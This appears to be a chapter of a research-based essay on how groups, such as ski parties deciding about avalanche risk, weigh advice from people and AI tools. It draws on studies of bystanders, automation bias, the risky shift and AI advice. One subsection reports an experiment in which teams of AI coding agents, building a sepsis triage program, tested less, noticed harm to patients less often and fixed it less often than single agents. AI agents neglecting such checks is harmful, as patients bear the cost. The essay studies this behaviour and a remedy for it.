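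The clients had sound reasons to trust their guides, who had professional training and taught avalanche courses, so this is a doubtful example of the expert halo. Two surviving clients, who had taken basic courses and made only a few backcountry trips, said that the guides had met behind closed doors. The closed meetings gave clients little chance to ask questions, though they don't show that any client had doubts. Three of the four guides died, and GearJunkie reports that two of the six survivors declined to comment for Sharaf's report, so it may never be known whether one of the guides argued for staying at the huts.

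### What digital tools tell a party

Avalanche educators designed decision aids partly to give skiers something better to rely on than habit or a confident companion. The Avaluator, a Canadian card, combines the danger rating with the seriousness of the terrain to give a recommended level of caution. Snowcard and Stop or Go are European equivalents, and both treat small parties or spacing between skiers as ways to reduce risk. Route-planning services such as the Swiss website Skitourenguru automate this kind of assessment. Skitourenguru combines the day's avalanche bulletin with terrain data and marks ski routes green, orange or red.

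| Tool | What it gives | Who usually sees it | Evidence about parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche bulletin | A danger level for a region, with advice | Anyone planning a trip | Skiers report relying on it |
| Decision card | A level of caution, or a decision to stop or go | Whoever carries the card | None of Zweifel's 29 groups formally used one |
| Route-rating service | A risk colour for each route | Whoever plans the trip | No known comparison of parties with and without it |
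| Chatbot | A plan in prose, with answers to questions | Whoever types | Reports of rescues |

Skiers' use of the avalanche bulletin gives the best idea of how they treat advice from digital tools. In Zweifel's survey, 85 percent of respondents strongly agreed that the forecast danger level mattered when they planned a trip. Some of the groups he interviewed trusted the forecast without checking conditions on the way. But a bulletin covers a whole region and can't show whether a particular slope will hold.

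Decision cards are more specific, but people don't necessarily use them. Zweifel asked every group about published aids. Most had used some of the same rules from memory, but none had formally worked through an aid. By then, researchers had reported benefits in theory and among people on avalanche courses, but those findings don't show whether a card changes what a party does when its leader wants to continue.

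Zweifel also proposed SOCIAL, a checklist covering a party's skills, organisation, communication, identification with the group, anomalies and leadership. It suggests actions instead of rating a slope. A party that used it might notice that the daughter knows more than the father. Zweifel developed it from earlier research and a workshop with avalanche educators, but did not measure its effect on decisions in the field.

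An app can give a more precise answer than a bulletin without having more information about the snow. It can't account for Ruth's crack unless somebody enters it, and users can tell little from a route's colour about what the app has left out. At Castle Peak, a map that shaded only steep ground would have shown the place where the party died as gentle, although the danger came from the slope above. An automated rating therefore has to estimate how far avalanches run as well as where they start. Sharaf noted that navigating by a phone map can be impossible in a blizzard, so a party may need to identify the danger before it leaves the hut.

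Chatbots can discuss a plan in ordinary language. The three hikers rescued on Mount Shasta had used one, but their account includes little about how the group decided. One hiker may have asked the questions while the other two went along, or all three may have read the answers and agreed. To tell which happened, we would need a rescue report that recorded who saw the advice and who doubted it.

Little research fills this gap. *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Hetland and colleagues, 2025) found 70 peer-reviewed papers, of which 50 used convenience samples and only three used random ones. The search ended in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Researchers don't appear to have compared the choices of ski parties with and without a route-rating app or chatbot.

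### Another expert or a reason to object

A digital tool could gain an expert halo much as a person does. Suppose Jonas's assistant has found the group a good hut, predicted the weather correctly and written a sensible packing list. The friends may come to trust it about snow stability as well, although none of those successes tested its ability to judge snow. Jonas could gain authority too, because he asks the questions and reports the answers. If he tells the others only that the route is "fine", they won't hear any warnings the assistant gave.

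A tool can also help the person who has doubts. If the phone shows the route in orange, Ruth can ask about the colour without telling Karin she is wrong. A single ally made Asch's subjects far more independent, and the group in Norway was ready to stop as soon as one person spoke. But nobody has tested on a ski slope whether a rating on a screen gives people the same courage as a human ally.

The effect probably depends on what the tool recommends. Suppose that on dangerous slopes Ruth would voice her doubts 30 percent of the time without an assistant, 70 percent if it rated the route dangerous and 10 percent if it rated the route acceptable. If the assistant recognises 80 percent of dangerous slopes, she speaks up on 58 percent of them (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1), almost twice as often as before. But on the dangerous slopes it rates acceptable, where the party most needs to hear about the crack,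 she speaks up only a third as often as she would without the assistant.

With these invented figures, Ruth would speak up less often overall if the assistant recognised fewer than a third of dangerous slopes. To find the real figures, researchers would have to ask each member of the party privately about the slope, then record what the tool recommended and who spoke up.

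## How responsibility thins out when people and an AI share a decision

Ruth might keep quiet about the crack even if she isn't afraid of contradicting her friends. She may assume that Karin saw it too, or that the assistant has already allowed for unstable snow. This is called diffusion of responsibility, and it can happen without pressure from the group. Psychologists found it among people who couldn't see or talk to one another.

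### Bystanders on an intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk about college life over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students couldn't find out how anyone else was responding. Some believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other students could too.

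| Other people who seemed to be listening | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students tested | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| Went for help before his voice cut out | 85% | 62% | 31% |
| Average time to respond | 52 seconds | 93 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Calculated chance that at least one listener would have gone for help before his voice cut out | 85% | 86% | 84% |

The last row uses a formula from the paper, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the share of students who went for help and n is the number of listeners. With five listeners, it gives 1 − 0.69⁵. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each one's lower chance of acting, but help would have come later. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had acted was about 50 percent with a lone listener and zero with a group of five.

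Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. They weren't indifferent, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to respond. Students who believed that others were listening responded more slowly, but said this belief hadn't affected what they did. People may not notice that sharing a task has changed their behaviour, so asking them about it can miss the effect.

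The finding has held up well in later experiments. According to Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*, a 1981 review found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53 percent in groups. The research was inspired by newspaper reports that 38 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping, but later researchers doubted whether any of them had heard her and failed to call the police.

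Outside the laboratory, victims often get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. This doesn't rule out diffusion of responsibility. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, and about four of them intervened. The footage can't show what the other twelve would have done alone.

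Danger may also change how people act when others are present. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, and sometimes reversed. Both findings are encouraging for five friends on a mountain, who also care about one another more than strangers do. But everyone nearby can see a street fight, whereas only Ruth saw the crack, so the other four can't make up for her silence.

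### Feeling less responsible, checking less and being blamed less

Sharing a task can change how responsible people feel, how carefully they check and how much blame they get if things go wrong. Any of these can change without the others. Ruth could feel fully responsible for the party and still not check the snow, because she believes Karin has. Karin could check it thoroughly even if she knew everyone would blame Jonas for an accident.

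Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for making less effort in a group than alone. Skitka describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people in groups of three thought of only 75 percent as many uses for an object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen. Loafing on that scale could cancel the benefit of a second person watching. Skitka's two-person crews missed about 31 percent of unannounced events, the same as people flying alone. If their lapses were unrelated, each crew member would have missed about 56 percent (0.56² is 0.31), nearly twice the solo rate. The co-pilots' arithmetic may also have contributed to that.

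Checking less can be sensible when others have already checked. Suppose a careful look at the snow finds a dangerous layer, if there is one, 70 percent of the time. If nobody else looks, Ruth's check raises the chance of finding the layer from zero to 70 percent. If the other four have already looked, independently and just as carefully, the chance that they all missed it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent, so her check is hardly worth the effort. But if all five skip the check because they assume the others have looked, nobody looks at all.

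An assistant makes the same reasoning more tempting. If it catches 80 percent of dangerous layers and its misses are unrelated to Ruth's, her check raises the chance of catching a dangerous layer by only 14 percentage points (0.2 × 0.7). But if the assistant has no information about this slope, her check still adds the full 70 points, even though she may think it adds 14.

Blame probably matters less to the friends, who risk their own lives, than to a jury or a tumour board. Knowing that any blame would be shared gives Ruth little reason to be careless, but it may comfort a doctor on a panel.

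### Leaving the checks to a monitor

Another study in Skitka's report measured how much an automated monitor reduces one person's checking. Eighty students flew the simulated flights alone, half of them with the monitor and half without it. The flights included 100 events, and the monitor failed to announce six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 percent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Both groups had the same instruments and neither got a prompt for these events, so the students with the monitor had evidently come to depend on its prompts.

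The participants didn't trust the monitor blindly. Skitka had told them that it could fail, and on average they guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They were no more accurate with the joystick than people without the monitor, so they didn't use the attention they saved to fly better. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68, so a monitor can be worth having even if it makes people much worse at noticing the events it misses.

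Afterwards, the students with the monitor rated how much it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. If the columns of the results table follow the order in its title, these ratings correlated at 0.44 with errors of omission and 0.66 with errors of commission. With only 39 students, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.14 to 0.66 for omissions and from 0.44 to 0.81 for commissions. The intervals overlap, so offloading may be equally related to both kinds of error.

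The correlations also do not show that offloading caused the errors. Feeling relieved of responsibility may have led students to stop checking, but students who stopped for another reason, such as boredom, may have decided afterwards that checking was the monitor's job. The question is also close to a measure of behaviour, because someone who rarely looked at the gauges could truthfully agree that the monitor had taken over the job. Trust could explain both the offloading and the errors, since students who believed that the monitor made them more accurate also made more errors of each kind (correlations of 0.44 and 0.59).

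The same ambiguity affects another of Skitka's results. The more often students thought the monitor failed, the fewer errors they made. Their doubts may have led them to check the instruments, but checking would also have shown them more of the monitor's failures.

### Punishing people who followed advice

Someone who does wrong on an adviser's recommendation might hope to escape some of the blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether they do, and whether it matters if the adviser is an AI. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Most first read advice from either a person or GPT-4 to take the selfish or the generous option.

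Another 633 people, all in the United States, then judged every combination of advice and choice. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point they spent cost the chooser three. These are the average amounts they spent on punishing selfish choices:

| | No advice | After selfish advice | After generous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 5.41 | 4.35 | 6.21 |
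| AI adviser | 5.41 | 4.33 | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it. Whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no significant difference.

The judges also divided responsibility between chooser and adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the chooser's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When people followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for human advisers and 35.74 for the AI, so the judges assigned slightly more responsibility to people who followed the AI. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people could shift blame to an AI more easily than to a human. Similarly, the groups that judged defendants with an algorithm's help blamed it for wrong decisions about as much as individuals did.

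Selfish choosers who had ignored the AI received 39 percent more punishment than those who had followed it, and even generous choosers received slightly more if they had gone against the advice. These results suggest that expecting to be judged could encourage people to follow AI advice whether or not it is good. A guide or a tumour board that expects an inquiry may worry that a mistake will look worse after overruling an AI than after following it. However, the selfish choosers acted alone and knowingly enriched themselves, whereas friends who misjudge a slope make a mistake in good faith. The judges also learned only which option the advice had recommended, not how persuasive it was.

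### When several people could have prevented the outcome

Naumov and Tao (2025) treat shared responsibility as a matter of logic in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. They work out which procedures never leave more than one person responsible.

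To see how the definition works, imagine that Jonas and Ruth are alone and will ski only if both agree. Jonas speaks first.

| Jonas says | Ruth says | Result | Who could have prevented this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" | "Go" | They ski | Both |
| "Go" | "Stay" | They stay | Ruth |
| "Stay" | Nothing, as it is already settled | They stay | Neither |

In the last row, Jonas isn't responsible, because Ruth might have refused, so he couldn't have guaranteed that they would ski. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this a responsibility gap. Their example is American states where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If the board refuses, the execution goes ahead, although neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live.

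Naumov and Tao prove that two people can rule out shared responsibility only if one of them can decide everything. With three or more people, the procedure must at some point hand the whole decision to one person, but earlier steps can determine who that is. They call this an "elected dictatorship". For example, Jonas could choose whether Karin or Ruth decides if the group goes or stays. If he picks Ruth and she says "go", only she is responsible, because Jonas couldn't have guaranteed that they would stay. Karin might have said "go" too.

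The main idea of the proof is that whoever makes the last real choice could have prevented the result by choosing differently. If somebody earlier could also have ruled it out, both are responsible. To avoid shared responsibility, nobody before the last person can have the power to rule anything out, so the last person must have every option available.

The theorem assumes that people take turns, that everyone knows what the others have already done, and that their choices alone determine the result, so it doesn't cover secret ballots. If the five friends put their votes in a hat and follow the majority, no single voter can guarantee either result, so by this definition nobody is responsible for a decision to ski.

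An assistant that only gives advice can't prevent anything, so by this definition it has no responsibility and takes none away from the friends. If they needed its approval before setting off, it would have a veto and share responsibility for their going. The theorem is only about who could have prevented an outcome, and it doesn't predict who will check the snow. Sharing the power to prevent an outcome can also make a party safer. If all five friends must agree before they ski, all five are responsible for going, but any one of them can keep the party off a bad slope.

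### Making people answer for their decisions

If people check less because they feel less responsible, telling them they will have to justify their work might make them careful again. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias. But these people may have been more careful to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that making people accountable would reduce the bias.

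In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how much professional pilots had to account for their performance in simulated flights. The cockpits had electronic displays, and the automation sometimes gave the pilots opportunities for errors of omission and commission. Varying accountability made no significant difference to how well the pilots performed.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. As with the students' ratings of offloading, the cause is uncertain, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more without the feeling causing the checks. Pilots' accounts of their decisions also weren't entirely reliable, as they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that hadn't been there.

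Telling professional pilots that they are accountable may have had no effect because they already feel accountable, since their jobs and their passengers' lives depend on their work. Novices might respond more, but that would need a separate test. Giving people a specific task instead of a general sense of duty may also help. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) recommends extending to automation the "monitor and challenge" approach that flight crews already use with one another.

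Responsibility also depends on what people have to answer for. Skiers who answer only for getting home safely rarely have to explain a bad decision, because bad decisions usually end well. If they had to report what they saw in the snow, it would be obvious who hadn't looked.

### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

Teams of only AI agents can also neglect checks that a single agent would make. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

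A single agent usually wrote a safer program than a team of one manager and eight coders. The share of sepsis cases caught differed by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but by only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

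Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't reliably close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of caught cases by an average of 26 points, enough to match a single agent, though the effect was uneven on two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same three behaviours explained the gap less clearly.

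Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test people, and there are good reasons to doubt that their result would carry over. The coders had mostly kept to their assigned parts of the program, and the lead's new instructions told it to look further. A person with the same instructions might forget them, or hesitate to overrule a more experienced friend. Giving the professional pilots a reason to take more responsibility made no measurable difference to their performance. The safety lead received a duty, the authority to act on it and a view of the whole program together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. If the friends asked Ruth to check the assistant's advice, the other four might also stop looking at the snow.

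## Whether AI advice makes groups take more or less risk

Feeling less responsible for a shared decision might lead people to accept more danger together than they would alone. Psychologists reported in the early 1960s that groups took more risk, and later found that discussion can also make groups more cautious. AI advice may strengthen or weaken the effect of discussion. Researchers have measured how advice changes the risks individuals take but have hardly studied groups, so part of the answer is an inference.

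### The discovery of the risky shift

Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, found that groups chose more risk than their members had chosen alone. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1962) reported the same result, which became known as the *risky shift*. Participants in the 1962 study read 12 stories in which somebody must choose between a safe course and a riskier one that brings a bigger reward if it succeeds.

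The people in those stories were imaginary, so participants risked nothing themselves. Bem, Wallach and Kogan (1963), in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, therefore asked participants to choose risks to themselves. They told 126 male students at the University of Colorado that they might take part in experiments on how smells, sounds and other stimulation affect problem-solving. Each kind of stimulation came in versions with a 10 to 90 percent chance of a side effect such as nausea, stomach cramps or a throbbing headache. Students chose a version, or none. Those who avoided the side effect would earn a bonus, from $2.80 at the lowest risk to $25 at the highest, while those who suffered it would leave with a dollar.

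The average bonus was about $2.50 at every level of risk (0.9 × $2.80 or 0.1 × $25), so a student who chose a higher level accepted more pain for almost no extra money on average. Even so, students choosing alone accepted an average risk of 65.5 percent. Eighteen groups of three then discussed the options and had to agree unanimously. Other students chose a second time without any discussion, under conditions that each copied one part of the group setting:

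| Second choice | Average change in the risk accepted |
|---|---|
| Alone, a week later | +1.1 points (not significant) |
| As a group, after discussion | about +5 points |
| Privately, after the group had agreed | +4.0 points |
| Alone, expecting others to see the choice | +1.9 points (not significant) |
| Alone, expecting to go through it with two others who had chosen the same | −1.3 points |
| Alone, expecting to discuss it and agree | about −5 points |

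Sixteen of the 18 groups chose more risk than their members' average. Members kept most of the increase when they chose privately afterwards, so they weren't just giving in to the others. Students who merely expected a discussion became more cautious. To explain both results, Bem and colleagues argued that someone about to propose a risk to others feels responsible for them, and that discussion then spreads this responsibility across the group. The experimenter saw groups readily defer to anyone who particularly dreaded a side effect, so bold members don't seem to have bullied the rest.

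The researchers never carried out the stimulation, so the students chose how much pain to risk without feeling any. The students were also strangers to one another. Runyan's *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds* compared friends with strangers and found that groups of friends chose significantly more risk. But these groups were choosing a gamble for somebody else, and friends might be more careful with their own lives.

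### Shifts towards caution

Diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why some groups become more cautious. Stoner later wrote a doctoral thesis about this, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts*. According to Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, hundreds of experiments have since shown that discussion can also make groups more hostile to outsiders, more lenient in punishing people or more extreme in their politics. Psychologists now treat the risky shift as one case of group polarization, which they measure by how far discussion moves a group's average away from a neutral point.

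The Colorado students fit this description too. They already accepted a 65.5 percent risk on average, so polarization would also predict a shift towards more risk. If 50 percent counts as the neutral point, their groups ended up about a third further from it than the students' initial average.

Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. According to *persuasive arguments theory*, people who lean the same way usually have different reasons, and they learn each other's reasons through discussion. Suppose four of the friends mildly favour going. Jonas has seen a good forecast, Karin knows an easy way down, and the other two each have a different reason. After talking, each has four reasons to go instead of one.

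*Social comparison theory* is about how people want to appear. If the friends admire boldness, each wants to be at least as bold as the others. Someone who learns that the others are keener than expected moves toward them, even without hearing a new argument. In a group that admires prudence, the same wish would make everyone more careful.

Social comparison theory and persuasive arguments theory make the same prediction for a group that leans one way, but *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* identifies a case where they differ. If a group splits into two camps of similar size, social comparison theory predicts that discussion will drive the camps further apart. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that discussion will bring them closer, because each side hears reasons it hadn't considered. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends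 the view that arguments alone can explain polarization. It replies to two critics, Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make the shift easier.

Neither theory fits all the evidence. Gabbay and colleagues had groups of three discuss bets on American football games, where bookmakers set a points margin that makes both sides of the bet about equally likely to win. Members of each group favoured the same side, so both theories predict larger bets after discussion, but only groups backing the favourite shifted significantly. The researchers think people discussed which team would win the game, which is easier to judge than whether the favourite would win by more than the margin. Backers of the favourite agreed on who would win, while backers of the underdog could disagree. A group's neutral point therefore depends on what its members are discussing.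 Friends who talk about how good the skiing will be may all lean strongly one way, even if they would disagree about whether the slope will hold.

Risk-taking also seems to depend on whether people have to decide together. In *Risk-taking in social settings*, Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2013) found that groups took more risk than isolated individuals. People who consulted each other but decided for themselves made similar choices to one another, and on average took no more risk than people who had consulted nobody.

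### Robots that encouraged or discouraged risk

Advice can push people towards risk or away from it. In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2020), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues tested encouragement from a robot. They asked 180 psychology students to inflate 30 balloons each on a screen. Each pump added a penny to that balloon's earnings, which students could collect at any time but lost if the balloon burst first. A third of the students played alone, a third next to a silent humanoid robot called Pepper, and a third next to a Pepper that urged them on. The encouraging robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a student stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

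Students with the encouraging robot made 1.23 times as many pumps as those playing alone (comparing medians) and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The silent robot made no difference, so a robot's presence alone doesn't explain the effect.

The encouraged students also earned 1.20 times as much. The chance that a balloon survives n pumps is (128 − n)/128, so someone who always aims for n pumps earns an average of n(128 − n)/128 pence per balloon. This average is highest at 64 pumps, at 32 pence. Anyone who stopped before 50 was therefore too cautious to earn the most, and the robot's encouragement was good advice. But a student who burst one of the 30 balloons lost only that balloon's earnings, while someone who goes too far on a slope may die.

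Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Robots to the Rescue*, repeated the game with 172 students and added a discouraging robot, which made remarks such as "I think you are risking too much." This time students played for raffle tickets instead of cash. I have converted the paper's regression coefficients into percentages by taking exponentials:

| Compared with playing alone | Discouraging robot | Encouraging robot |
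|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 37% fewer | 4% fewer (not significant) |
| Burst balloons | 33% fewer | 3% fewer (not significant) |
| Points earned | 36% fewer | 6% fewer (not significant) |

Discouragement had a large effect and reduced students' points by more than a third. Students with a better impression of the discouraging robot pumped even less. Encouragement had no detectable effect. The margin of error, from 14 percent fewer pumps to 8 percent more, excludes an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

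Gummerum and colleagues suggest that their comparison group happened to contain bolder people. That group rated their willingness to take risks at 4.07 on average on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.52 in both robot groups. But each extra point went with only about 5 percent more pumps, so the gap in ratings would account for about 3 percent more pumps. Students also gave these ratings after the game, so the robots may have influenced their answers.

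The first experiment's estimate was less certain than its standard error of 0.01 suggested. The follow-up used a method that allows for large differences between people, and its standard error was 0.06. Even with that larger error, the first effect (0.17 on the same scale) would be nearly three times its standard error, so it probably wasn't just noise. In the first experiment, Hanoch and colleagues also found that students playing alone cut back after a balloon burst, while encouraged students didn't, but in the follow-up the three groups reacted to bursts in much the same way.

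Gummerum and colleagues also describe two related experiments. In one, encouragement combined with touching the robot increased risk-taking further. In the other, which used human and robot characters on a screen, discouragement reduced risk-taking and encouragement had no significant effect. Discouragement has therefore reduced risk-taking in both experiments that tested it, while encouragement has increased it in two of four. All of them used the same balloon game, so these results don't establish that people generally follow cautious advice more readily.

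### Pension portfolios and the risk people accepted

The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* found that both conservative and aggressive AI advice influenced people. Its 400 participants were South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 with workplace pensions in which savers bear the investment risk. They divided an imaginary balance among eleven products, then saw an AI portfolio that put either 20 percent (conservative) or 60 percent (aggressive) into high-risk products. They could then revise their choice. Their bonus depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation.

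People who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than those who saw the conservative one. Their expected annual return was 1.2 points higher, and its volatility (how much returns vary) was 2.1 points higher. The average starting portfolio lay between the two recommendations, so the aggressive one increased people's risk and the conservative one reduced it. Neither group got a detectably better return for the risk it took.

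Four out of five participants changed their portfolio, and those who did moved about halfway to the AI's recommendation. The average across all participants, including those who changed nothing, was 41 percent of the way. About 27 percent of participants believed their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, although this was true for only 3 percent. Those who wrongly believed this moved less towards the advice.

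Half the participants also saw a one-paragraph explanation of the recommendation. Choices reflected 41 percent of the difference between the two portfolios with an explanation and 32 percent without one, but this gap could be due to chance. Persuasive arguments theory might lead us to expect a clearer benefit from giving reasons, though such a short explanation is a weak test of the theory.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

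AI advice can also increase risk by making people less willing to say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the second experiment, they showed prepared wrong answers instead of using a live model.

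| Share of questions people declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Second experiment, prepared wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| Fourth experiment, 10 cents won or lost per answer | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth experiment, same stakes, AI answer shown automatically | 39% | 7% |

In the third experiment, without money at stake, AI advice raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 while their rate of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, people asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when they could win or lose money, compared with 5.3 when they couldn't. But people with AI available still declined far fewer questions than people without it.

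Since the questions were chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, the fall in accuracy doesn't show how much AI advice usually hurts or helps. Participants had no warning that the advice was so poor, and some newer models answered most of the questions correctly. With a reliable adviser, it makes sense to say "I don't know" less often. The experiments do show that people became much less likely to decline to answer when an AI answer was available, even a wrong one.

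Declining to answer a film question is like staying off a slope that nobody can judge. If the friends would normally go home when they can't tell whether the snow is safe, a confident "acceptable" from the phone could remove their reason to go home. An assistant that answered "I can't tell from here" might keep them cautious, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test that kind of advice.

People can also trust an AI adviser without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Participants rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was significant. ChatGPT endorsed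 what people were already inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Such agreement may not change what one person does, but in a group it could add another argument for the side that members already favour.

### The missing experiments with groups

No published experiment appears to have measured how much risk real groups take with and without AI advice. Chiang and colleagues gave every group AI advice, and their participants weren't choosing how much risk to take.

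Daneshi and Brass (2025), in *Does the risk-taking behaviour of a group influence individual risk-taking behaviour?*, came closer to testing this by placing 99 people in a virtual room with five computer-generated characters. People took more risk in a balloon game when more of the characters were also playing, especially if the characters played boldly. But each person decided alone, and the characters gave no advice.

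Simulations can't fill the gap yet. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) replaced the people in group discussions with AI agents. Across 24 versions of the simulation, discussion moved the agents' average opinion by −0.09 points, where a positive number would have meant polarization. Encouraging the agents to express their values made them talk more but didn't polarize them. Human groups often do polarize, so these agents are a poor substitute for them.

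A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether groups respond to AI advice as individuals have. Researchers could ask both groups and individuals to play the balloon game with cautious advice, bold advice or none. Until someone does this, any claim that groups will respond the same way is an inference.

### A simple model of discussion and advice

To see what that inference would imply in a simple model, suppose the friends rate the risk they are willing to take on a ten-point scale, where 5 is neutral. Before talking, they average 6.5, which is 1.5 points above neutral. If discussion adds 40% of that gap to their average, it rises to 6.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 7.1.

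They then give the assistant's advice a weight of 0.35, slightly less than in the pension experiment. If it recommends a risk of 4, they settle on 0.65 × 7.1 + 0.35 × 4, or about 6.0. If it recommends 8, they settle on about 7.4. The cautious advice more than cancels the effect of the discussion, while the bold advice adds to it. Advice of about 5.4 would bring them back to 6.5, where they started.

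The order matters too. If the friends see the advice first, it changes their average before discussion exaggerates it:

| | No advice | Advice of 4 | Advice of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice after discussion | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Advice before discussion | 7.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

Each extra point of recommended risk raises the final figure by 0.35 if the advice comes last, and by 0.49 (1.4 × 0.35) if it comes first. Early advice can also reverse the effect of discussion. Discussion would normally raise a group's average from 5.5 to 5.7. If the group first sees advice of 3, its average falls to about 4.6, and discussion then makes it slightly more cautious.

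These figures only illustrate the reasoning. The 0.4 is an assumption, although it is close to the shift of about a third in the Colorado experiment. The 0.35 comes from people deciding alone, and groups may give advice more or less weight. The model uses the same weight for cautious and bold advice, which the second robot experiment gives some reason to doubt. It also treats the friends as a single average, so Ruth's crack can't change anyone's mind, and it doesn't account for whether the advice is right. Finally, the friends must either ski the slope or not. If they go whenever their figure is above 7, advice that moves it from 7.1 to 6.0 keeps them at home, while advice that moves it from 7.1 to 7.4 doesn't change their decision.

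### How costly errors change the calculation

Taking less risk doesn't necessarily improve a group's decisions, and deferring more to AI may make them better or worse. Chiang and colleagues found that groups deferred more, by 13 percentage points when the advice was right and 15 when it was wrong. If following wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice, this extra deference improves decisions overall when the AI is right more than about 54 percent of the time.

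On a slope, the errors don't cost the same. Suppose that following wrong advice costs k times as much as rejecting right advice, and that the AI is right in a share q of cases. The groups' extra deference gains them 0.13q and costs them 0.15k(1 − q). It therefore pays only if q is greater than 0.15k/(0.13 + 0.15k):

| Cost of following wrong advice, compared with rejecting right advice | AI accuracy needed |
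|---|---|
| The same | 54% |
| 5 times | 85% |
| 20 times | 96% |
| 100 times | 99% |

These thresholds apply when the assistant recommends going. If the friends wrongly follow that advice, an avalanche may catch them, but if they wrongly reject it, they only miss a run. When the assistant recommends staying, wrongly rejecting its advice is the more dangerous mistake. If that mistake is 20 times as bad as wrongly following the advice, extra deference is worthwhile as long as the AI is right more than about 5 percent of the time. A party could therefore reasonably follow an assistant's warnings without relying on its advice to go.

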